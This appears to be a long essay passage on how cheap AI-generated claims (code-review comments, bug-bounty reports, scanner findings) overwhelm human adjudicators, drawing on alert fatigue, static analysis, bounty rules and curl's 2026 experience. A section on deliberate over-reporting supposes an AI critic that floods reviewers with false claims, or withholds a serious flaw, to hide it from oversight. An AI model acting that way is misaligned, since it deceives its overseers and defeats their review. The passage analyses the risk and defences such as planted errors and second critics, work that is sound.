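A growing backlog should show up in the number and age of open claims, but some open claims have been read. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues collected 54,791 comments that AI reviewers had left on proposed code changes in 342 open-source Python projects (*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, 2026). About 71% were marked as resolved. Of the 15,652 unresolved comments, only 1,056 had received a reply.

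The other 14,596 may include many correct dismissals, since a developer can see that a comment is wrong and move on. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of the unresolved discussions in which developers did reply, and the most common explanations were that the suggestion was incorrect or that the design was intentional. Someone would have to judge a random sample of the unanswered comments to find out how many valid ones went unread.

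Bugcrowd founder Casey Ellis thinks the design of many triage queues makes backlogs worse. In *Needle problem?*, Ellis (2026) explains that Bugcrowd and others built their queues to avoid ever turning away a real vulnerability. Checking a false report takes an hour, but rejecting a real one leaves the bug in place, may drive away the researcher, and lets the next person who finds the bug exploit it. A skilled person therefore checked every plausible report. That worked while plausible but false reports were rare, but Ellis argues that it fails now that AI can produce them in bulk.

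Ellis's example is Microsoft, whose queue Joe Miller described at a security conference in 2026. Submissions had grown tenfold to about 10,000 a month, and an engineer needed at least an hour to establish that a reported issue did not exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix had peaked at 42% and then fallen to 24%. If 42% of the original 1,000 or so monthly reports had nothing to fix, checking them would have taken about 420 hours. At 24% of 10,000, it takes at least 2,400 hours a month, the work of about 15 full-time engineers. These figures are approximate because Ellis took them from a talk, but they show that a queue can need far more people even when a smaller share of its reports have nothing to fix.

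Ellis still believes that triagers should try not to miss real vulnerabilities. But when time is short, triagers who fully check each report they open can miss more of them than triagers who check quickly and accept some mistakes. Suppose triagers have 100 hours for 300 plausible reports, of which 12 are real. If a full check takes an hour, they can open 100 reports and find about four real flaws. If a 20-minute check recognises 60% of real flaws, they can open all 300 and find about seven. The quick check wrongly rejects about five real reports, fewer than the eight left unread with full checks. But a wrongly rejected report is easier to blame on someone than an unread one, which may be why organisations prefer full checks.

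### Shallower inspection

Showing that overload makes inspection shallower would require varying how much time reviewers have and counting the errors they miss. Patent offices come close to such a test because examiners get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. According to research cited in *Flow-by-Flow*, examiners search less and grant more patents after promotion, and those patents are less likely to be valid on average.

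Evidence from code review is weaker. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 others. Of the respondents, 35% said that they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to at least half the time. Compared with the time before AI-assisted coding, 47% said this happened more often and 19% said it happened less often. More than half (56%) said review left them feeling more drained than before, while 24% disagreed. However, the developers were reviewing code rather than claims about it, only 9% of the people invited took part, and the study did not measure whether they missed more bugs.

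*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers in the public AI projects of 224 organisations made fewer and fewer comments per thousand lines of code, whether or not AI had written the code. Reviewers may have been paying less attention, but the code changes may also have become longer, or automated tools may have removed the small faults that people used to comment on.

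*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. They approved 30.5% of the code in the first half of their reviews and 36.6% in the second. If they had stopped reading carefully, their comments might have become less specific or less varied, but neither happened. The higher approval rate doesn't show that the reviewers had become careless, because the agents' code may have improved.

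Distrust can also make people read more closely. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from developers' accounts, proposes that sceptical reviewers find more faults in AI code but work more slowly. A team that reacted to false claims this way would keep the quality of its judgements, but its backlog would grow.

### Habitual dismissal of drug alerts

People may also learn to dismiss claims without considering them. Hospitals call this alert fatigue and have studied it for more than twenty years. When a clinician prescribes a drug, software may warn that the patient is allergic to it or that it interacts badly with another drug. The clinician can accept the warning or override it.

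*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. These overrides weren't necessarily mistakes. For example, a clinician can appropriately override a warning about combining two drugs if the patient has already taken them together without trouble. In studies that checked overrides against guidelines and patients' records, between 29% and 100% were appropriate.

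Even when most overrides are appropriate, clinicians may miss most of the alerts that matter. The table uses two studies from the review, both of drug interaction alerts. Its last column assumes that every alert clinicians accepted deserved attention. If some did not, clinicians missed a larger share of the alerts that did.

| Setting | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrongly overridden, per 100 alerts | Accepted, per 100 alerts | Important alerts missed |
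|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 92% | 82% | 17 | 8 | 67% |
| Primary care | 60% | 68% | 19 | 40 | 32% |

The intensive-care clinicians made better decisions when they overrode an alert, but they accepted so few alerts that they missed two thirds of the important ones. The primary-care figures come from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so typical clinicians may have missed fewer.

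Some of these mistakes put patients in danger. In the primary-care study, more than a quarter of the inappropriate overrides raised the risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure. Poly and colleagues also report an intensive-care study that found 16.5 adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. At those rates, if four in five overrides were appropriate, the inappropriate ones would still account for about 60% of the adverse events.

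These studies don't show that the number of alerts caused the mistakes. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two possible causes, that clinicians receive too much information to sort at once and that they gradually stop responding to an alert they have seen many times. It used three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians, who had received more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations.

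For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders, and acceptance of six new reminders did not decline in the months after they were introduced. The results are therefore better evidence that crowding and repetition reduce acceptance than that clinicians slowly form a habit of ignoring reminders. But patients with complicated conditions trigger more reminders and leave clinicians less time to deal with them, and the researchers could adjust for this only roughly.

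If the same holds for AI critics, repeated claims may do more damage than we would expect from their number. Users of a scanner that reports the same rejected finding every week would learn that most of its output is old.

### How developers treat warnings about their code

Software companies have had a similar problem with static analysis, which searches code for mistakes without running it. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* describes Coverity's experience selling such a tool from 2002. A false-positive rate above 30% could easily lead customers to ignore the tool and overlook the real bugs among the false ones. As they lost trust, they also labelled complicated real bugs as false, which lowered their trust further. If the first three or so reports were false, customers tended to dismiss the whole tool. Coverity aimed to keep the false-positive rate below 20% in its established checks.

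The developers drew these lessons from about 700 customers, not from an experiment, and a company that sells a bug finder has some interest in blaming users for rejected reports. But their examples are convincing. One programmer wrongly insisted that C lets a program write one element past the end of an array. Coverity gave up some kinds of analysis because users could not follow the explanations. For years it didn't look for errors caused by parts of a program running at the same time, although it could find them fairly easily.

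*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes a week in May 2009 when hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from a tool called FindBugs. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%. Many of the warnings were true but too minor to act on, so not fixing them was often the right decision. Google later showed the warnings during code review, then stopped in 2011, partly because developers had lost confidence in them.

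Google counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if developers take no useful action on it, even when the warning is true. This count is a better measure of how much a tool annoys people than of how often it is wrong. One check warned developers that they had passed too many values to a function. About once a week, a developer complained that the warning was mistaken, but it was right every time. The complaints stopped after Google rewrote the message to explain which format codes the function accepted. The clearer message prevented these harmful dismissals without any change in the check's accuracy.

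### Accepting what is wrong

Overloaded reviewers may also accept false claims. To show this, researchers would need to give people different numbers of claims with known answers and compare how many false ones they accept. Such direct evidence is scarce, but studies show that people checking AI agents can miss errors even when they have the agent's full record.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 results were wrong. In six cases the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants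 noticed, but none of them got the correct answer.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

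The researchers then built a new interface around the checklist and compared it with the original. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, and the other two results are rough estimates because there were so few participants. But people who are more confident in a wrong answer have less reason to look again. In the experiments on confirmation bias, people likewise became more confident in wrong answers after checking them. An interface that helps reviewers judge more claims per hour may therefore make them more confident while they make just as many mistakes.

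### A higher bar and less time for other work

Adjudicators who receive too many claims may start demanding more before they act on one, as curl did when it raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability. The best evidence would be the same claim receiving different verdicts at different volumes, and the behavior of Coverity's customers is close to that. They generally fixed the bugs when their code produced fewer than about 1,000 reports, but when it produced more, they often recorded the existing bugs, left them alone and fixed only new ones. Coverity's developers thought this was more sensible than it sounds, because changing code that has worked for years can break it.

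A list of reported defects becomes less useful as developers work through it. Chou (2005), in *False positives over time*, points out that developers fix the real defects but leave the false positives in place. If a tool reports 70 real defects and 30 false ones, and developers fix 60 of the real ones, three quarters of the remaining reports are false. Someone who joins the project at that point and samples the list could conclude that the tool was never any good.

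Some companies avoided better versions of Coverity's tool. One had fixed about half of its 2,400 reported errors when an upgrade raised the count to 3,600. The manager was furious because the team's work seemed to have made things worse. Other companies never upgraded, which guaranteed their error counts improved.

Judging claims also takes time from other work. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 28% of developers said that review affected their other duties at least half the time. This had become more common for 32% and less common for 21%, a difference that could be due to chance. One interviewee said colleagues kept asking, "When do I do my own work?" Reviewers might judge every claim correctly and still provide worse oversight, because they no longer have time to look for flaws the critic didn't mention.

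### When ignoring everything is rational

In the examples so far, people dismissed too many claims by mistake. But an adjudicator who reasons correctly may also decide to ignore every claim, including the true ones. This happens when true and false claims look alike and the average claim fails the break-even rule.

Suppose judging a claim takes an adjudicator two hours and catching a flaw saves 30 hours. A critic sends 100 claims, ten of them valid. Judging them all takes 200 hours and saves 300, so it is worth doing. Now the critic adds 100 false claims that nobody can tell from the others. Judging all 200 would take 400 hours and still save only 300, so the adjudicator does better to judge none. The ten flaws remain, and the project loses the 100 hours it would have gained, even though the adjudicator spent no time on the extra claims.

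*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) formally models this problem in banking. Banks have to report transactions that might involve money laundering, and governments fine them if they fail to report a real case. If the fines are too high, banks protect themselves by reporting transactions that hardly look suspicious. Investigators then have more reports but less information about which customers to investigate. An AI critic has the same incentive to over-report if it loses points for missed flaws but not for false alarms.

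More reports don't always mean less information, though. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks' reports before and after the authorities inspected them. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. At least some banks had apparently been holding back reports that investigators could use.

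Fatigue can disappear once people stop reading claims. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a participant said one system's alerts were so poor that nobody relied on them, "so there's no fatigue involved there". Such a hospital would score well on a survey of fatigue. Some hospitals switch alarms off entirely, according to *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on patient monitoring.

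People who ignore every claim also can't learn that the claims have improved. Reports to curl became much more accurate within a few weeks in early 2026, and a project that had stopped reading its reports would have missed the change. Judging a few randomly chosen reports would have revealed it.

### Can AI critics exhaust the people who use them?

The argument that too many claims can weaken oversight has four premises: claims take little effort to make, judging them still takes a lot of effort, nobody can rank them reliably, and the overseer cannot ignore them.

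Claims are cheap to produce. The $315 scan produced findings at about nine cents each. Claims with good evidence cost more, but still much less than an expert's time.

Judging a claimed flaw still takes a lot of work in many cases. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarises a paper for the Association for Computing Machinery by six authors, who expect that people will still have to assess the added volume of AI contributions, though their quality may improve. AI help has not clearly solved this problem. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82% of developers had used AI for review, yet those who had used it found keeping up slightly harder than those who hadn't. This may be because overloaded people are more likely to turn to AI. Among developers who had seen AI-generated review comments, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid. Each check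 takes time, though the amount varies enormously, as it did with the reports to curl.

The premise about ranking is weaker. AI critics do often misjudge their own findings. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Anthropic models on patches that looked right but were wrong. In one setting, the small Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches, even though it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. An overseer who read only the rejections would have missed those 16 descriptions.

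However, a ranking can be useful without being very accurate. In the example with 200 claims, suppose a crude ranking puts seven of the ten valid claims among the first 40. Judging those 40 takes 80 hours and saves 210 hours, so the adjudicator no longer has to choose between judging every claim and judging none. Bug reports contain useful clues, such as how the reporter found the fault, and AI reviewers of papers are far more reliable about some kinds of error than others. The premise holds only when such clues are missing or no longer separate true claims from false ones.

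Whether an overseer can ignore claims depends on who sends them. The curl project cannot choose who sends it reports, and any report may describe a flaw that attackers will find next. A company that runs its own AI critic can limit the number of claims, retrain the critic or replace it. This control is the main reply to the argument that too many claims weaken oversight, and Google's practice shows that it can work. Google's code-review system lets users mark a warning as "Not useful", and if too many do, Google disables the check until its author improves it. The limit is 10%, which Sadowski and colleagues admit was somewhat arbitrary at first. By January 2018, developers were pressing "Not useful" 250 times a day, while reviewers were asking for a fix more than 5,000 times a day.

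*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and introduced a more selective version with 75% fewer alerts. That still leaves about 12 alerts per admission, although only about four of the original 48 were clinically significant. Even if the new version kept all four, two thirds of its alerts would be insignificant. If it dropped any of them, the cut in alerts reduced patients' safety.

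The reply therefore depends on the overseer knowing which claims are false. Developers click Google's button on warnings they dislike, which can include true warnings they don't understand. If a company trained an AI critic on these clicks, the critic might learn to report flaws that are easy to accept and leave out the difficult ones, much as Coverity stopped looking for some serious errors. A better measure would come from experts carefully judging a regular sample of claims, including claims the critic would normally withhold. This also takes expert time, but the overseer can decide how much.

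Rules can also prevent reviewers from ignoring claims. If a law or a company's own policy requires a person to answer every safety claim from a critic, the company's internal inbox starts to resemble curl's. A critic in one organisation can also send its claims to another. Anthropic can tune its scanner, but the maintainers elsewhere who judge its findings can't retrain it. They can ask for changes or withdraw from the service, as curl said it might.

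The argument is therefore strongest for public inboxes and for overseers who are required to answer everything. A company that controls its critic can avoid exhausting its reviewers if it notices the problem, but it may miss real flaws as a result.

### Over-reporting on purpose

The discussion so far has assumed that the critic is careless or badly trained. A critic might also over-report deliberately, to keep a particular flaw from being noticed or to get people to stop using the critic. The false reports to curl and Google have simpler explanations and are not evidence that any AI system has done this.

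Deliberate over-reporting would make claims harder to rank. Careless false claims tend to have recognisable faults, but a critic that had information about how people sorted its claims could avoid those faults. Its past precision would also be a poor guide, since it might report honestly on most work and over-report only where the stakes were high. The over-reporting might even be intended to make the overseer ignore the critic.

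Such a critic would still have limited power over an organisation that controls it. The organisation could protect reviewers' time by capping the number of claims, though the critic could then use its allowance on trivial points and leave out the serious flaw. That would be under-reporting, which planted errors and a second, independent critic can help detect. Over-reporting is riskier for the critic than silence because each false claim would leave a record, while silence leaves nothing to check. Over-reporting would be most dangerous where reviewers are already overloaded, since they would probably attribute a few more false claims to the critic's usual unreliability.

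## Asking more of those who make the claims

An overseer who can't retrain a critic can still set conditions for the people who submit its claims. A condition may reduce the number of claims, raise the share that are correct, or make each one less work to judge, but almost any condition also keeps out someone with a real finding.

### Reproducers, patches and summaries

Many bounty programmes now refuse reports that come without a reproducer. GitHub, where most open-source developers keep their code, tightened its programme in May 2026 and now asks for a working demonstration of every bug. In *Raising the bar*, the company told people who relied on submitting many reports that one validated finding is worth more than ten speculative ones. The stricter rules had apparently not been enough, because two months later GitHub split the programme into public and private schemes (Hale, 2026, *GitHub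 restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, usually requires anyone who reports a flaw in the network's software to demonstrate it on a small private copy of the network. Unit tests, which run one piece of a program in isolation, don't count, because they leave out the defences in the rest of the system. The attack must also start from conditions that could arise on the real network. A comparable rule at curl would require reporters to show that a plausible application triggers the fault, which would exclude many of the strange option combinations that AI models try.

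A reproducer makes it easier to decide whether a fault exists but helps less in deciding whether it matters. All 45 findings in the November OSS Scanner batch came with one, and 40 were not vulnerabilities. Requiring one also used to deter people who hadn't tested their claims, because reproducers were hard to make. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that making one is now "just a prompt or two". Google began requiring reproducible memory errors for its most important projects in March 2026 but still had to freeze its open-source bounty in October.

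Some real flaws are also hard to demonstrate legally. Oyama and colleagues cite GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked passwords and keys. Triagers closed its reports of leaked private keys without a reward because they wanted proof of exploitation. GitGuardian could have obtained that proof only by attacking someone's system.

curl encourages reporters to send a patch as well. *Do excellent vulnerability reports* explains that even an imperfect patch helps the team understand the flaw. Few reporters send one, according to Stenberg's October slides. Making patches compulsory would exclude people who can find a flaw but not repair it, and would save little time, since the repair is usually quick once the team understands the problem.

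The short human-written summary that Stenberg asked for in June takes an honest reporter a few minutes to write. Asking for it mainly excludes people who can't explain their own finding, which is the purpose. But four months later he was still complaining about reports hundreds of lines long in which the reporter had left all the communication to an AI. A submission form could enforce a word limit, but it couldn't verify that a person wrote the summary.

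### Reputation and limits

Lowering a bad reporter's reputation has little effect if that person can open a new account. Requiring reporters to earn a good reputation first avoids this problem, because a new account starts with none. Since February 2026, the Node.js programme on HackerOne has blocked reporters without a record. Sherlock, a platform for testing cryptocurrency software, withholds payment from researchers until they have sent enough valid reports and a high enough share of their reports has been valid. Code4rena, a similar platform, lets people with poor records submit fewer reports.

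These rules should raise precision, but they exclude skilled newcomers. That would be a serious loss for curl, because most of its reports come from people who had never sent it one. Newcomers' records from other projects would help, and Stenberg expects curl may eventually need such shared information. In the comments on *Death by a thousand slops*, a reader suggested that newcomers with a real finding could ask a trusted researcher to vouch for them. Past performance is also an imperfect guide, since hackers_ had a decent reputation before sending the false WebSocket report.

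A limit on submissions can improve precision, the share of submitted claims that are valid, if reporters know which of their claims are strongest. Suppose a reporter has ten claims, two with a 60% chance of being right and eight with a 5% chance. If the reporter sends all ten, 1.6 will be valid on average, a precision of 16%. With a limit of two, the reporter would send the two strongest, of which 1.2 would be valid on average, a precision of 60%. The adjudicator would have eight fewer claims to judge but would miss 0.4 real flaws on average. If the reporter could not tell which claims were stronger and sent two at random, precision would stay at 16% on average.

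Immunefi, another cryptocurrency platform, allows newcomers one report a day until they earn their first payment. curl has no such limit for security reports, but in October 2026 it reduced the number of proposed code changes one contributor can have open at once to two, as Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. These limits restrain a single prolific sender but do nothing about a thousand people who each send one bad report, which is closer to how Stenberg described curl's problem in 2025.

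### Fees and deposits

People have repeatedly urged curl to charge a fee for each report and refund it if the report is good. In July 2025 Stenberg agreed that a fee would probably slow the flood, but he thought it hostile for a project that tries to be open to everyone. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* he added that international payments are complicated, that refunds and complaints create more work, and that a fee would keep out some people with legitimate findings. He did not rule out charging later.

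His readers suggested answers to several of these objections. A project could refund everyone who made an honest mistake, or charge only new accounts. It could also let anyone report for free and ask for a deposit only from people who wanted a reward. This last proposal largely answers the worry about access, though someone still has to handle the money. Other readers doubted that fees would work. One feared that researchers would instead publish their findings or sell them on the black market, and another thought that people sending junk reports would accept the fees as long as one report in a hundred paid off.

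Whether they would depends on the size of the deposit. Suppose a reporter has probability *q* of being right, earns a bounty *b* for a valid report and loses a deposit *d* for an invalid one. If the report takes no effort to write, submitting it pays on average when *qb* exceeds (1−*q*)*d*, or equivalently when

q > d / (b + d).

The table gives the reporter's average profit for a bounty of $1,100, about what curl used to pay.

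| Chance of being right | No deposit | $10 deposit | $25 deposit | $100 deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $11 | $1 | −$14 | −$88 |
| 5% | $55 | $46 | $31 | −$40 |
| 15% | $165 | $157 | $144 | $80 |

The reader was therefore right about a $10 deposit, which a reporter with a 1% chance of success would still pay. A $25 deposit would deter that reporter. A $100 deposit would deter someone with a 5% chance, but it would also halve the profit of someone with a 15% chance, who may have spent days on the report.

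The project can set the deposit so that people submit only claims worth judging. If a verdict takes 1.75 person-hours and finding a flaw is worth 35 person-hours, a claim is worth judging when its chance of being right exceeds 5%, and the matching deposit is $58. If finding a flaw is worth 350 person-hours, the threshold falls to 0.5% and the deposit should be about $6, so a project that would lose more from a missed flaw should ask for a smaller deposit.

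The calculation assumes that reporters know how likely they are to be right. Someone convinced by a chatbot of a false claim may put the chance at 90% and willingly pay the $100. A deposit also needs a reward to balance it. Now that curl pays no rewards, a reporter could at best break even, and would need to think that credit for the discovery was worth the risk.

Cantina, a platform where researchers look for flaws in blockchain software, takes deposits on some of its bounties. It refunds them for valid findings and ordinary rejections, and keeps the money only if a finding is low-effort or AI-generated. This protects people who make honest mistakes, but it also does less to deter weak reports. If Cantina kept the deposit for half of all invalid reports, someone with a 5% chance of being right would again expect to gain, by $7.50, after paying a $100 deposit. Someone also has to decide which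 reports were low-effort, and reporters can dispute that decision too. At curl, where AI played some part in every recent report, a rule against AI-generated findings would have to define them much more narrowly. Cantina's instructions also partly confirm Stenberg's worry about administration, since staff have to recover money by hand when someone sends it the wrong way.

The Ethereum Foundation avoids refunds. A reporter must first "burn", or destroy, a small amount of the network's currency. Nobody has to hold the money or deal with complaints about it, and most people who study Ethereum already own some. But careful reporters lose the fee too. According to the foundation's submission form, replies now take several days because of a large increase in reports, so the fee and the strict proof rules together have not kept the volume down.

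### When hurdles drive away good reporters

Oyama and colleagues model how such rules can hurt the company they are supposed to protect, extending earlier work by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang. In the model, a software vendor pays bounties, expert researchers look for severe flaws to report, and attackers look for severe flaws to exploit. Less skilled researchers look only for minor flaws and have little effect on the result. The vendor announces its bounty, and experts join until another would gain nothing by joining. Everyone then decides how hard to search, and whoever finds a flaw first gets the benefit.

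A platform rule such as a deposit or a compulsory reproducer makes it more costly for experts to take part. Attackers never use the platform, so the rule doesn't affect them. The vendor's cost is

damage from attacks + bounties + β × the experts' total search effort.

The triage burden, β, is the cost of processing the reports that one unit of search effort produces. It combines the cost per report with the number of reports, and the model cannot separate the two.

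In the main example, a stricter rule cuts the number of experts from about 26 to nine. Those who remain search harder, but their total effort falls from 9.25 units to 3.68. Attackers win more often, which costs the vendor 1.18 units of money after counting what it saves on bounties. The vendor also saves 5.57β on triage, so the rule helps it only if β exceeds 1.18/5.57, or about 0.21. At a β of 0.4, the vendor gains 1.05. If a breach did a third as much damage, the threshold would fall to 0.12.

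A platform might not notice the harm. Each remaining expert's chance of being the first to find a given flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, so researchers seem more successful even though the vendor becomes less safe.

The threshold applies to a vendor that leaves its bounty unchanged. In the main example, a vendor that keeps adjusting its bounty never gains from the rule, because it can reduce reports more cheaply by paying less. The harm also depends on whether attackers look for the same flaws as researchers. In data from the research organisation RAND, under 1% of flaws were found by someone else within 90 days and about 40% within 14 years, so attackers may take a long time to find a flaw that a discouraged expert would have reported.

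As Oyama and colleagues admit, the model contains no low-quality reports, so it can estimate the damage from losing good reporters but cannot show whether a rule is worthwhile overall. If a rule also stopped low-quality reports, the vendor would save more and the threshold would be lower. If confident but mistaken people kept submitting while busy experts left, the vendor would suffer the extra damage and still receive most of the low-quality reports.

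The paper also suggests a test that doesn't depend on β. A rule certainly helped if the vendor's savings on triage and bounties exceed the damage from one breach multiplied by the fall in valid severe reports. Suppose a rule saves $40,000 a year and valid severe reports fall from six to four. The vendor certainly gained if a breach would cost less than $20,000. If a breach would cost more, the test is inconclusive, because attackers might never have found the two unreported flaws.

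### What curl tried in 2026

curl made three large changes to how it received reports in 2026.

| Change | Reports afterwards | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| No rewards after 31 January | A sharp drop in February; more than one a day by May, few of them false | Reports went to GitHub for a month; AI tools improved |
| No reports accepted from 1 July to 3 August | Seven in the first week after reopening, one of them confirmed | Summer holidays |
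| Low- and medium-severity reports public from 26 October | Eight in the week to 21 November, none of them confirmed | curl joined OSS Scanner and was raising its threshold for "low" |

When curl returned to HackerOne in March, Stenberg couldn't tell whether reports had dropped because the rewards had ended or because people hadn't yet found the new address. Reports later rose, which shows that curl could receive a great many without paying for them. By November it had confirmed nearly as many vulnerabilities in 2026 as in all the years it offered the bounty, so ending the rewards did not stop people from finding flaws. Even so, some professional researchers may have moved to projects that pay, as Stenberg had predicted in 2025.

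The July closure was meant to give the maintainers a rest. They kept serving customers with support contracts and postponed the next release by two weeks, according to Stenberg's announcement, *curl summer of bliss* (2026). In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg says the maintainers felt relief within days and returned to new features and contributors' neglected proposals. He knew of one report that reached him by email, which he ignored. The rules for organisations that assign CVE numbers require an answer within 72 hours for some critical flaws, but no such case arose.

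At one report a day, about 33 would have arrived during the closure, and at the spring's confirmation rate about five of those would have been vulnerabilities. The team expected many of them to arrive in August. The first report came half an hour after reopening, but the week's total of seven was ordinary, as Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. Nobody knows whether the other senders gave up, waited longer or never started looking. Stenberg is also on other projects' security teams and saw no real slowdown there in July, so the lull was probably not general.

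The relief ended in October, when about ten reports a day arrived for several days. The curl project decided to handle all but the most serious ones in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg concedes that this doesn't reduce the work per report, but he hopes more people will share it. Attackers can now read about a minor flaw before users receive the fix, but he accepts that risk because these flaws do limited harm. He also thinks reporters are unlikely to publish a serious flaw by mistake, since they hardly ever understate what they have found.

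By 21 November, curl had merged code from over 200 people in 2026, a record, and volunteers were fixing problems described in public reports, as Stenberg described in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*. Stenberg was spending more time reviewing their work, so part of the burden remained in the form of review. Reclassifying a supposed vulnerability as an ordinary bug had become easy because the report was already in the right place. Some people had also begun to report AI-discovered bugs without calling them vulnerabilities, which avoids one kind of over-reporting.

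It is harder to say whether the number of reports changed. In *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, Stenberg counted more than 50 public reports by mid-November, which may or may not include the 45 from Anthropic's scanner. On 5 December he wrote in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026* that curl was still receiving quite a lot of reports, and that they had become harder to count because most went directly to GitHub.

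None of these changes isolates the effect of a rule, because AI tools were improving throughout the year, several changes overlapped, and curl had no second inbox under the old rules for comparison. A bounty platform could better measure that effect by applying a new rule to a random half of its new accounts, then comparing the two halves to see how many junk reports the rule prevented and how many valid ones it lost.

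### Do outside reports still deserve special treatment?

Filippo Valsorda, who once led the security team for the programming language Go, used to tell new colleagues that a maintainer may ignore any bug report or proposed change except a report of a vulnerability. The people who sent those reports gave the project a rare insight and kept it secret until a fix was ready, so maintainers owed them a quick answer and public credit.

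Valsorda (2026) argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, published in June, that this exchange has lost its basis. He writes that language models are as good as almost any security researcher, and that maintainers and attackers can both run them, so secrecy protects users less than it did. The ability to tell which findings are real is scarce, and a stranger can't help much with that. Reading outside reports is about as productive as reading a model's output, so he concludes that maintainers should run the models themselves and spend their time on judging, fixing and preventing flaws. A few days earlier he had argued that curl's July closure went too far, but by the time he wrote the essay he could no longer defend that view.

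curl's figures give him some support. About 15% of outside reports in the spring were vulnerabilities, compared with 11% of the scanner's findings in November under a stricter standard. Stenberg also thinks that if curl had not asked for the scan, other people would probably have found and reported the same flaws one by one. A project that orders its own scan can more easily choose when to deal with the results. When 25 more findings arrived in early December, curl put them off until after its next release, knowing that the scanner had rated all of them low.

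Stenberg rejects the suggestion that curl should ignore reports made with AI. Many of them describe real flaws, and some maintainers have contracts that require them to deliver secure releases. Valsorda also wants the flaws fixed, but he expects maintainers to find them with their own tools, which is the doubtful part of his argument.

The Mythos scan in May covered curl's HTTP/2 code and reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities anywhere. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported the HTTP/2 flaw, a memory-safety error that could let a server run its own code. If the flaw was already there in May, a very capable model had missed it. Different tools and instructions find different flaws, and even the same scan can give different results when repeated. Outsiders therefore contribute extra searches that a small project would otherwise have to pay for. Valsorda admits that not everyone could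 yet run the best models, though he expected open ones to catch up within three months.

Outsiders can also help judge claims, as Tong did by supplying a working reproducer. Valsorda makes an exception for reporters the maintainers already trust, which might cover Anthropic, but a reproducer the team can run itself would be nearly as useful from a stranger.

Secrecy also still has some value. Stenberg has noticed that whenever curl publishes fixes, people give them to AI models to search for similar mistakes nearby. Attackers can do the same, so a published flaw gives them a lead they would not get from scanning the whole program. Under its October policy, curl follows Valsorda's view on minor flaws but keeps serious ones private. If Tong had found the HTTP/2 flaw at the start of July, the report could have gone unread at curl for a month.

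## Using machines and structured argument to sort claims

A team can rely on a stranger's reproducer because it can run the script itself. It can also rely on a failing test (a short program that compares what the software does with what it should do) or a proof that a computer can check. Machines then do part of the adjudicator's work in seconds, no matter who sent the claim.

Suppose a critic claims that a calendar program miscounts the days in a year and sends a test that the program fails. The failure shows that the program's answer differs from the test's, and someone has to decide which is right. If the critic wrongly treated 1900 as a leap year, a correct program will fail the test. Even if the test is right, it may not represent real use, since a program for booking dental appointments can get the year 1900 wrong without harming anyone.

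A passing test rules out failures only on the inputs it tries, whereas a proof can cover every input. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so nobody has to follow the argument or trust its author. But someone must still read the statement being proved. Suppose a developer proves that a sorting program always returns its items in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list also satisfies that statement, because the developer forgot to require that the output contain all the original items.

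At curl, about 200 automated jobs screen code contributions, but machines do far less of the work on vulnerability reports. In his October slides, Stenberg lists checks that include fuzzing, tools that catch memory errors while the program runs, and searches for banned functions and lookalike characters. These jobs enforce standards that the maintainers have already written down. Someone who reports a vulnerability is claiming that curl is unsafe even though it passes all these checks, so passing them again can't refute the claim.

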